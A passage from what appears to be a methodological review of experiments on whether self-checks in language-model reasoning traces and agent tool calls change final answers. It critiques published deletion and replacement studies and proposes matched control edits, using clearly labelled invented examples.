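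A second test suggests why the rates are so low. The researchers gave the judge only the end of each trace. The judge answered correctly from the last 5 per cent of the trace for all 120 QwQ-32B traces tested and for at least 96 per cent of the DeepSeek-R1 traces. If the closing lines reveal the answer, deleting one earlier step can have little effect on the judge's answer, whether that step is a check or a calculation. Garcia found the same problem with the answer line of short worked solutions.

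An experiment that used this test on checks would therefore see few changed answers. Suppose it had 200 pairs, and that removing an ordinary step changed the answer 1.8 per cent of the time. Three or four of the control edits would then change an answer. The experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if removing a check changed about 8 per cent of answers, more than four times as many. If removing a check changed the answer twice as often as removing an ordinary step, the experiment would usually miss the difference.

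Zhai and colleagues also measured how much of a trace they could cut from the end while the model still answered correctly. In six of the eight model-benchmark combinations, the first step alone was enough in at least half of the traces. But they always kept at least the first step, so the measure can't show whether that step helped or the model could have solved the problem with no written reasoning.

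They explain the long traces with a mathematical model of training in which each step attempts progress, idles or stops. The model assumes that verification is a form of idling and that idling doesn't raise the chance of a right answer. Their theorem depends on this assumption, so it isn't evidence that real checks are idle.

### Altering the numbers in a check

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* scores each sentence of a trace by its effect on the model's confidence in its final answer. The researchers shift the numbers in a sentence by 1, 2 or 3, cut the trace after it and have the model answer at once. A check often supports an answer that earlier steps have already reached, in which case spoiling the check alone may change nothing. They therefore repeat the test after also shifting the numbers in all the earlier steps:

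- Effect of a step = probability of the original answer with the step as written − probability with its numbers shifted
- Score = half of (size of the effect after intact earlier steps + size of the effect after shifted earlier steps)

The check in the notebook trace illustrates the score, using invented probabilities. When steps 1 to 4 are intact, the model gives the answer 6 a probability of 0.98 after the real check and 0.96 after a spoiled one such as "32 + 23 = 54". When steps 1 to 4 are spoiled and point to 8 notebooks, those probabilities fall to 0.60 and 0.20. The score is the average of the two differences, (0.02 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.21. An experimenter who spoiled only the check would have found an effect of 0.02 and concluded that the check had almost no influence, although it can help the model reach the correct answer when the main calculation goes wrong.

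This improves on deleting the check from an intact trace. Most steps still score low. On competition problems, the average score for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was about 0.03, and only 2.3 per cent of steps scored above 0.7. About 12 per cent of checks scored below 0.005 for this model, compared with 21 per cent for Nemotron-1.5B.

The 12 and 21 per cent figures are hard to interpret because the researchers don't give the same figure for steps that are not checks. Checks would be among the more influential steps if 40 per cent of ordinary steps also scored below 0.005, but among the less influential if only 5 per cent did. A matched control arm would settle this with little extra work, since the scoring method works on any sentence.

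The researchers add that spoiling the steps before one of these near-zero checks could always turn a right answer wrong, even where the check contained enough information to correct it. This result follows largely from how they picked the checks. A score below 0.005 means that the two effects add up to less than 0.01, so with the earlier steps spoiled, restoring the check's true numbers can't have raised the probability of the right answer by even one percentage point. A check that rescued the answer would have scored too high to be included.

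Scoring one sentence at a time may also understate the effect of a check that spans several sentences. In one example, the model calculates the side of an octagon as about 4.142 inches and rounds it to 4.14. It then writes "Wait", repeats the subtraction with more decimal places and reaches 4.14 again. Every sentence in the repeated calculation scored below 0.005. The whole passage might have had more effect than any single sentence, but it probably did little here because it confirmed an answer that was already right.

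The edit preserves more than a deletion does, because it keeps the sentence's position, length and nearly all of its wording. But it replaces a true check with a false one, so the score measures whether the model follows bad arithmetic. With the earlier steps intact, a model could ignore "32 + 23 = 54" because the sum is plainly wrong, even if it had relied on the correct version. The researchers delete sentences that contain no numbers, so the scores mix two kinds of edit.

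A further experiment tried to make ignored checks affect the model's answers. The researchers took traces in which the model answered wrongly despite a correct check after the spoiled steps. They then adjusted the model's activations over the check, in a direction typical of high-scoring steps. At the best layer, this recovered the right answer in about 51 per cent of cases.

Every case in that experiment began with a wrong answer, so any disturbance could only help. In a related test with the same feature, the researchers compared the chosen direction with random adjustments of equal size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on competition problems, the chosen direction corrected 53.6 per cent of wrong answers and a random one corrected 21.4 per cent. For Nemotron the figures were 91.2 and 76.5 per cent, so most of the apparent success there did not depend on the chosen direction. The text includes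 no random-adjustment figure to compare with the 51 per cent.

### Were the performative steps bound to leave the answer unchanged?

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports that the answer never changed during 1,704 suspect steps from 314 cases. Kang and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of the passages written after a first answer left it unchanged. If as few as 5 per cent changed it, a random sample of 1,704 such passages would contain about 85 changes. The count of zero may therefore reflect how the steps were chosen.

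After each step, the researchers use the model's internal activations to estimate the probability it assigns to the correct answer. They also record whether the text has stated that answer yet. They put a step in the suspect group, which they call confabulated, if the activations and the text differ on whether the model has reached the answer and the probability barely changes during the step.

The second condition nearly guarantees the result. A check that exposed an error would normally shift the probability substantially, and the researchers classify steps with large shifts separately, as hidden reasoning. If 95 of 100 checks confirm an answer and five overturn it, this rule will tend to drop the five and keep the 95, none of which overturned an answer. Finding zero overturned answers is therefore very weak evidence that models never check anything, though it does confirm that the rule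 selects steps where the answer is stable.

In the notebook trace, the model writes the right answer, 6, in step 4 and checks it in step 5. By then its activations should also favour 6, so they would match the text and step 5 would not be a mismatch. Confabulated steps, as the main text defines them, should therefore include few ordinary checks of a correct answer that the model has already written. Many are probably calculations, plans and other steps towards an answer that the model already favours. Some may be checks of intermediate results, but the researchers did not label the steps by function.

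### Nearby cuts and borrowed text

Two experiments in the same study are more useful here than the count of 1,704 because their controls come from within the same trace. In the first, the researchers cut 2,088 traces at a confabulated step and made the model answer. Accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than when they cut one or two steps away, and 7.8 points higher than when they cut at a random point.

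Much of the larger figure comes from how the researchers chose the step. Where a trace had several confabulated steps, they cut at the one where the correct answer had the highest probability. A model that answers at that point should do better than one that answers at a random point, whatever the steps contain. With the nearby cut, which is a much fairer control, the effect is nearly two-thirds smaller.

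| Benchmark | Traces | Accuracy compared with a nearby cut | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA (planning) | 39 | +10.3 points | 2.6 to 20.5 |
| BBH logical deduction | 400 | +8.0 | 2.5 to 13.5 |
| BBH tracking shuffled objects | 325 | +7.7 | 2.8 to 12.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic exams) | 400 | +4.5 | 1.8 to 7.5 |
| MATH-500 | 363 | −0.3 | −4.4 to 4.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 161 | −0.6 | −4.3 to 3.1 |
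| PrOntoQA (symbolic logic) | 400 | −4.5 | −9.8 to 0.8 |

On MATH-500, where answers take more computation, the two cuts gave equal results. The researchers conclude that the late steps are unnecessary on tasks with simple answers, but that on harder calculations a cut may remove work the model still needs. The pooled figure of 2.8 points is therefore a poor guide to research on checks, most of which uses maths. Like ROM's cuts, these cuts test where to stop a trace, not what a single step contributes.

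The second experiment is closer to a matched control edit. The researchers replaced one confabulated step with text of the same length from a confabulated step in another problem, and left the rest of the trace intact. They also made the same kind of replacement at a step one or two places away, and at a random step outside the group. After each replacement, they forced the model to answer. Across 1,733 traces, accuracy fell by 0.2 points after replacing the confabulated step, 2.0 points after replacing the nearby step and 2.1 points after replacing the random step.

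The confabulated steps seem to matter slightly less than other steps in the same trace. The differences of 1.7 and 1.9 points have p-values of 0.039 and 0.028. If those are uncorrected, Holm's method for two comparisons raises both to 0.056. The researchers point out that many control steps came after the model had settled on its answer, so some of the control steps may also have had little effect on the answer, which would shrink the difference.

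The 0.2-point fall is an average over tasks with opposite results. Replacing the confabulated step raised accuracy by 9.7 points on the shuffled-objects task and lowered it by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, so the step did affect the model's answers. An answer-change rate would have shown this effect.

The controls are also imperfectly matched to the target steps. The borrowed text is as long as the step it replaces, but the target and its neighbour can differ in length. If the confabulated steps are shorter, replacing them removes less text. The nearby control is well matched on position, but the random control is not, and neither is matched on style. The design would be well worth reusing to study verification steps, with labelled checks as targets and controls of similar length.

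### More or fewer reflective steps in training traces

Long reasoning traces can remain useful after heavy pruning, possibly because many of their reflective steps are unnecessary. To test this explanation, Lyu and colleagues deleted 30 or 50 per cent of the steps in each trace and varied how many of the deleted steps were reflective. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the shortened traces and measured its accuracy on new problems.

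The researchers tagged a step as reflective if it contained a keyword such as "wait", "hmm", "reconsider" or "wrong". They chose which steps to delete using two automatic importance scores. The first comes from a model trained to recognise text worth keeping, and using it tends to remove many reflective steps. The second is based on how predictable the text is, and using it removes fewer. The researchers then repeated the deletions with each score, but removed the share of reflective steps that the other score would have removed, keeping the total deleted the same. Among both reflective and other steps, they deleted the lowest-scoring ones first.

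This gives four comparisons in which the number of deleted steps and the scoring method are the same, and only the share of reflective steps differs.

| Steps deleted | Scoring method | Maths: fewer reflective deleted | Maths: more reflective deleted | General: fewer reflective deleted | General: more reflective deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Trained model | 27.0% | 27.2% | 38.1% | 39.9% |
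| 50% | Predictability | 27.1% | 27.7% | 42.0% | 40.5% |
| 30% | Trained model | 25.4% | 23.8% | 35.9% | 38.2% |
| 30% | Predictability | 22.0% | 23.3% | 40.5% | 38.8% |

Deleting more reflective steps raised accuracy by an average of 0.1 points in maths and 0.2 points on the general benchmarks across the four rows. Lyu and colleagues call the impact negligible and conclude that the useful content is spread across both reflective and other steps.

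I would put less weight on "negligible" than they do.

The maths scores are too noisy to support this conclusion. Student models trained on traces with 30 per cent of the steps deleted scored between 22.0 and 25.4 per cent, worse than those trained on traces with half the steps deleted (27.0 to 27.7) or none (27.1). Unless deleting fewer steps really does more harm than deleting more, chance alone is moving these scores by several points. The maths benchmarks include AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, and each student model answered each problem once.

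In all four comparisons, the student's general scores were 1.5 to 2.3 points lower when the researchers overrode the scoring method's own choice of steps. This happened whether they had deleted more reflective steps or fewer. With only four comparisons, it could be chance. It could also be that departing from the method's ranking lowers scores equally in both directions, for reasons unrelated to reflection. Because the researchers ran the swap both ways, the two losses roughly cancel in the average. If they had used only one of the two scoring methods, they might have reported that deleting reflective steps helps, or that it hurts.

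The keyword rule is a bigger problem for studying checks. It tagged 30.2 per cent of the steps in the long traces. If checks make up about 5 per cent of steps here, as in the traces that Pardinas and colleagues and Li and colleagues labelled, at most about a sixth of the tagged steps are checks, and the comparison mostly concerns other sentences that contain "wait" or "hmm". The controls match the tagged steps only in number, so the two sets of deleted text may also differ in length and position.

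This result comes from training a student model, which is another reason it doesn't directly show whether a check affects the answer that follows it. Deleting a check from a finished trace leaves in place any correction that followed it, so the student loses little, although the original model might have answered wrongly without the check. The student may also keep checking even if it was trained on fewer reflective steps. Lyu and colleagues found that students trained on shortened versions of long traces kept much of their wordiness.

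### Corrections and failed attempts

Checks that find something wrong, such as the corrections Lee and colleagues mapped, are better evidence that some checks matter. The rise from 64 to 84 per cent correct is large, but the figures also imply that many corrections were unnecessary. If each correction replaced one step, at least 48 per cent replaced a correct step with another correct one.

A model is also more likely to revisit a step that looks doubtful. Its second attempt might be right 84 per cent of the time even if it only rewrote the step without testing anything. Resampling the next step from the same point, as described earlier, would show whether testing the step matters or a second attempt is enough.

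The labels also introduce some uncertainty, because language models drew the links between steps and judged which steps were correct. The best model scored 0.646 out of 1 on finding and naming links when compared with the researchers' own annotations. It scored 0.869 on another 30 traces, but for those the researchers edited the model's links instead of drawing their own, which tends to raise agreement.

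Lee and colleagues also compared the links in their map of the text with the causal links between steps that Bogdan and colleagues' method measures, and found that the two did not correspond. This is a reason not to use the map as a substitute for editing, since a conclusion can cite a corrected step without depending on it in the model's computation, or depend on it without citing it.

Feng and colleagues' removal of failed lines of reasoning shows how an edit can help a model by removing something harmful. Such an edit can also remove a useful check, because a failed attempt often ends with the check that exposed it. Suppose a model answers correctly in 60 of 100 continuations when the trace contains a failed attempt and the check that rejects it. Deleting both raises this to 70, but deleting only the check lowers it to 45, because the trace no longer shows that the result is wrong. An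 experimenter who deletes only the whole passage will correctly conclude that the model does better without it, but might wrongly infer that the check was useless, when it added 15 correct answers while the failed attempt was in the trace. To separate the two effects, the experimenter has to delete the check alone in one arm and the whole passage in another, each with a control edit of matching length.

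## How does the control change when the check is a tool call?

Many reasoning models now work as agents that can run code, search or edit files over a series of turns. They often check their work with a tool, for example by running tests on a program they have just changed. Such a check consists of the call, the tool's output, and whatever the model later writes because of that output. The call may also change files, and its output can contain information the model didn't have. If an edit removes the sum "30 + 24 = 54", the model can do the sum again, but if an edit removes a test result, the model can't reliably work out from its own text that the test failed.

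In this invented example, an agent has 30 turns to fix a function that reads prices:

- Turn 9: it writes a complete fix to the file prices.py.
- Turn 10: it reads invoice.py, another file that uses the function. The output has 38 lines.
- Turn 11: it runs the project's tests. The output has 41 lines and shows that the function read "1.299,50" as 1.299 instead of 1299.5.
- Turn 12: it changes the fix to handle European prices.
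- Turn 13: it runs the tests again, they pass, and it finishes.

Turn 11 is the check to edit, and turn 10 is a possible control. Both calls go through the same tool, the command line.

### Where building ends and checking begins

Programmers run code constantly while writing it, so a labelling rule has to define which runs count as checks. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) give a usable rule in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* They find the earliest call after which the agent has a complete solution it could submit, even if it is wrong. Anything the agent then does to get outside evidence about that solution counts as verification. In the example, the solution is complete after turn 9.

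Their rule is narrower than the definition of a check used so far because it excludes tests of unfinished work. An experimenter who wants to include those tests has to label them separately, and must keep them out of the controls whether or not they are included.

Under the same rule, displaying a file the agent has produced counts as a check, but reading an untouched file to understand the task does not. Reading invoice.py can therefore serve as a control, but reading prices.py after turn 9 can't.

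Sometimes one call both finishes the solution and tests it. If the agent had written prices.py and run the tests in a single command, Luo and colleagues would record the call as containing the first check and would not try to split it. Deleting that call would also delete the fix. The experimenter can instead hide only the test output. The matching control would hide part of the output of another mixed call, such as one that writes a file and then displays an unrelated file. Otherwise, the experimenter should exclude such calls and report how many there were.

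These boundaries are hard to label consistently. Three language models labelled each run, and all three agreed exactly on the boundary in 74 per cent of cases.

Even a clear test run may give the model information besides whether the test passed. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined test files that agents wrote while fixing software. On the issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about 20 statements per issue that print a value and 5 that test a condition. Deleting the output of such a run also deletes the printed values, which the model may have needed for its next edit.

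### Three ways to edit the call

| Edit to the check | What it tests | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the call, its output and any text that relies on them | Whether the outcome depends on making the check | Remove a non-checking call in the same way |
| Keep the call but show "Output unavailable" | Whether the returned information matters once the model has decided to check | Show the same notice for a non-checking call |
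| Keep the call but return a different output | Whether the model responds to what the output says | Return a different output of the same length for a non-checking call |

In each row, the control should be a call to the same tool at a similar turn, with a similar amount of output and the same kind of side effect. The general steps for drawing and checking controls still apply.

Removing the whole unit comes closest to deleting a written check, but it removes several things at once. *TACO* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to use tools, points out a similar problem with comparing outcomes before and after a call. The later outcome also reflects the reasoning that the output prompted, so the difference measures the value of the whole branch, not just the output.

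Withholding or replacing a tool's output keeps the call in place, which matters because making the call can affect a model whatever it returns. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, studied models that zoom in on part of an image before answering a multiple-choice question. They replaced the enlarged section with one of the same shape from elsewhere in the image, and measured the right option's lead in probability over the most likely wrong one. For DeepEyes, this lead grew by 0.412 after the real section and by 0.359 after the irrelevant one. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it grew by 0.200 and 0.001 respectively. If they had only compared DeepEyes before and after the real zoom, they would have attributed the full 0.412 to the image content, which contributed only about 0.05. A model could likewise become more confident just from having run a test, although zooming in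 is not itself a check.

Replacing a result with a false one adds new content, as it does with a written check. If turn 11 returned "6 passed", the agent would probably stop with a faulty program. A fair control would have to be equally misleading, but a false line in invoice.py may never matter. Replacing the result with genuine but irrelevant output, such as results from another part of the project's tests, avoids some of this problem.

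A search allows a closer match, because its output comes in separate pieces. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from a list of ten search results and lets the agent continue from there. If an agent searches to confirm a date, the experimenter could delete the document that gives the date in one arm and another document from the same list in the other. The call, the turn and most of the output would be identical in both arms. *Bridge Evidence* attributes everything the agent does differently afterwards to the deleted document. If the agent's choices vary by chance, some of those differences may have nothing to do with the deletion, so the experiment would still need reruns with the full list.

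### Restoring the files and the turn budget

By the end of the example, prices.py handles European prices. If the experimenter deleted turn 11 from the transcript and restarted the agent with those files, the agent would find a working program, and the check would seem useless. So the experimenter has to restore the files to their state at the point of the edit and give each continuation its own copy.

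A forced answer doesn't work well here either. If the experimenter deletes turn 11 but replays the recorded command from turn 12, that command makes the same change to prices.py whether or not the model saw a failure, so the final program can't differ. The model has to write its own continuation instead.

One way to restore the files is to repeat the recorded commands in a fresh environment. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) did this for agents handling refunds and stock in a simulated online shop. They repeated every action up to the chosen step and confirmed that each output matched the original byte for byte before changing anything. Their simulation always gives the same output for the same action, and they haven't shown that the method transfers to ordinary computing environments. Real test output often includes the time taken, for example, so an exact comparison would fail on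 harmless differences. An experimenter could ignore times and compare the files instead.

Luo and colleagues replayed runs in real command-line environments, and 98 per cent of the replays produced a usable grade. This suggests that replay is practical, though a usable grade doesn't prove that every file was the same. The alternative is to restart from a saved snapshot. *TRACER* (2026), which studies how much tool output an agent should keep, uses the same snapshot for both conditions and gives the paired runs the same random seeds. This reduces noise, though probably less once the runs diverge.

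Some side effects matter to the task. In one trace from Luo and colleagues, the agent has to complete a mathematical proof and produce a compiled version of it. It checks the proof by compiling it, which also creates the required file if the compile succeeds. Removing the check and its effects would leave the file missing, so the agent could fail even if its proof was right. The experimenter can keep the file in every arm and delete only the text, or choose a control call that also creates something the task needs.

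Intact reruns are still needed when the files are restored. Canale and Soulis chose failed runs that succeeded only 3.5 per cent of the time when restarted at the first irreversible action, such as a refund. When they restarted the same runs at random steps with the agent's original action, 27.7 per cent succeeded. In one run, they restarted the agent five times at each of three steps, and it succeeded zero times from step 34, three times from step 42 and once from step 43. Five restarts per step are very few, but the chance of recovery clearly can depend on the starting point, so an intact rerun should start at the same step as the edited run.

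A limit on turns works like a limit on tokens, so the agent should have the same number of turns left in every arm. If the check were at turn 11 and the control at turn 25, for example, the experimenter could allow 19 further turns after each.

Equal starting budgets don't ensure that the agent will use them equally. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues replaced every image section the models requested. On one benchmark, Mini-o3's accuracy fell from 87.8 to 23.6 per cent, and 84.8 per cent of its runs reached the limit on tool calls. The models often flagged the image as wrong and repeated the request. When the researchers required an answer at the limit, accuracy partly recovered but stayed well below normal. An experiment that withholds test results could produce the same kind of loop.

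It is worth reporting how many runs reach the step limit in each arm and grading the program as it stands at that point. Canale and Soulis set aside 31 runs that had used up their steps, and 26 of them had already completed the task.

### A test run paired with a file read

In the pricing example, every arm can start from the same state. Each continuation begins at turn 12 with 19 turns remaining, prices.py as the agent left it in turn 9, and the temporary files from the test run still in place. Only the text of turns 10 and 11 differs between arms.

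The outcome is whether the final program passes a separate set of tests that the agent can't see. Comparing the text of the programs would be too strict, because two correct fixes are rarely identical. The invented results below are for 100 continuations per arm.

| Arm | What the model sees before turn 12 | Programs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Intact rerun | The file contents and the failed test | 82 |
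| Test run removed | The file contents | 64 |
| File read removed | The failed test | 79 |
| Test output withheld | The file contents and a test command with no output | 70 |
| File contents withheld | The failed test and a read command with no output | 78 |

Removing the test run leaves 15 fewer passing programs than removing the file read. Withholding the test output leaves 8 fewer than withholding the file contents. The second gap may be smaller because the visible test command prompts the agent to run the tests again. A study would repeat this on many traces and count how often the agent reran the tests in each arm.

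As with written checks, removing one test run doesn't stop the agent from making another. If it reruns the tests immediately, it sees the same failure and loses only a turn. To prevent this, the experimenter would have to withhold the output of every later test run and, in the control arm, of a similar number of file reads. These edits happen while the agent is working, so each has to target a kind of command instead of a turn number.

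The file read may not be inert. The agent might learn from invoice.py that some customers use European prices, which would help it find the fault that the test would reveal. In the simulated shop, Canale and Soulis found that success rose by an average of 41.1 points when a replacement action made the agent read something it had skipped. A first reading of a relevant file is therefore an ordinary control. The experimenter can get closer to an inert control by having the agent reread an unchanged file that it has already seen in full.

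The experimenter should also choose a file read that later text doesn't mention. If turn 11 began "invoice.py uses European prices, so I'll run the tests", the transcript would still contain the main finding of turn 10 after that turn was deleted.

### The same warning in a different place

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) contains the closest published example of a matched control for tool output. It studies tools that fail without an error message, for instance by returning a negative price. The system compares each result with patterns from earlier fault-free runs. If the result breaks a pattern, the system adds a warning and a list of alternative tools for the agent. In the main experiment, this raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9 to 28.1 per cent across four models.

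To test whether the warning's position mattered, they used a shorter warning that the result might be unreliable, again with the list of tools. One arm attached it to the faulty result. The placebo arm left the faulty result unmarked and attached the same warning to the next result that broke no pattern. Each arm ran 57 workflows (multi-step tasks) on each of two DeepSeek models.

| Arm | V4 Flash | V4 Pro |
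|---|---|---|
| No warning | 12 of 57 | 14 of 57 |
| Warning on the faulty result | 16 of 57 | 17 of 57 |
| Same warning on the next suitable result | 17 of 57 | 15 of 57 |

Warnings on the faulty result raised completion by 7.0 and 5.3 percentage points over no warning, but the gain over the placebo was only 0.88 points, or one workflow in 114 (95 per cent interval −4.39 to 6.14). Without the placebo comparison, a reader might have concluded that the agents benefited from learning which result was wrong.

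The experiment is too small to show that position doesn't matter. The interval includes a 6-point advantage for the correct position, about as large as the gains over no warning, neither of which was statistically significant. Panthi and Abdelfattah put the smallest detectable difference at about 18 points, which they take from another of their controls. Only 11 of the 114 pairs had different outcomes here, so the formula given earlier yields an estimate of about 8 points. Both figures are larger than the effect the experiment was meant to explain.

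The misplaced warning used as a placebo also listed alternative tools, as the real warning did, and that list seems to be the part that helped. In a later test with a warning on every result, completion was only 0.88 points higher than with no warning when the list was removed, and another 11.4 points higher when it was included. The misplaced warning also came soon after the faulty result, so the agent could still go back and replace that result.

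The experiment adds a warning rather than removing a check, so it doesn't directly test whether checks matter. But its design would suit the withheld-output edit. The experimenter could replace a test result with "Output unavailable" in one arm and do the same to the next non-checking result in the other, provided the two results are of similar length.

Two problems in the same project are also relevant to experiments on checks. When the researchers reran the unwarned V4 Flash agent on the same 57 workflows, it completed 17 instead of 12. That 8.8-point change, with no edit, is larger than the 7.0-point gain from the warning. In another experiment, they chose where to insert faults by counting steps, but only 58 per cent landed on the intended tool, so they discarded that run and targeted the tool by name.

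### How often tool checks find errors

Tool checks seem to expose errors far more often than written checks in maths do. Luo and colleagues examined ten agents on 89 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each. They replayed every run to the first complete solution and graded that solution. On average, 32 per cent of these solutions were correct. The agents almost always checked them, and the first round of checks exposed 61.43 per cent of the wrong ones. So the checks exposed an error in roughly four in ten solutions, whereas 85 to 95 per cent of the written checks described earlier only confirmed a result. An experiment on tool checks should therefore need less oversampling to find enough checks that expose errors.

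When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. When it reported none, the solution was right only 51.52% of the time, so a passed check is weak evidence that a solution is correct. The agents repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected.

Average accuracy rose from 32 to 57 per cent by the end of the runs. A rough calculation from the figures for each agent suggests that about 18 of those 25 points came from runs in which the first round of checks exposed an error. This is consistent with the checks being useful, but Luo and colleagues deleted nothing from the runs. An agent that hadn't seen the failed test might have reread its program and found the fault anyway.

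Chen and colleagues intervened by changing the instructions instead of the transcript. They asked two models to write new test files and told two others not to, on 500 software issues each. The number of solved issues did not change by a statistically significant amount for any of the four models. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, solved 13 fewer issues when told not to write tests, a change of −2.6 percentage points (interval −6.4 to +1.2). Its runs also used 35.4 per cent fewer model calls, so the amount of work changed along with the testing.

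The agents could still run the project's existing tests or check their code in other ways, so these results don't show that tests are useless. GPT-5.2 solved 359 issues under each instruction, but 27 issues went from unsolved to solved and another 27 went from solved to unsolved. There were no reruns under the original instructions to show how much changes by chance. A matched control would give the agent an equally long instruction not to create some other kind of file, such as written notes, without interfering with its testing.
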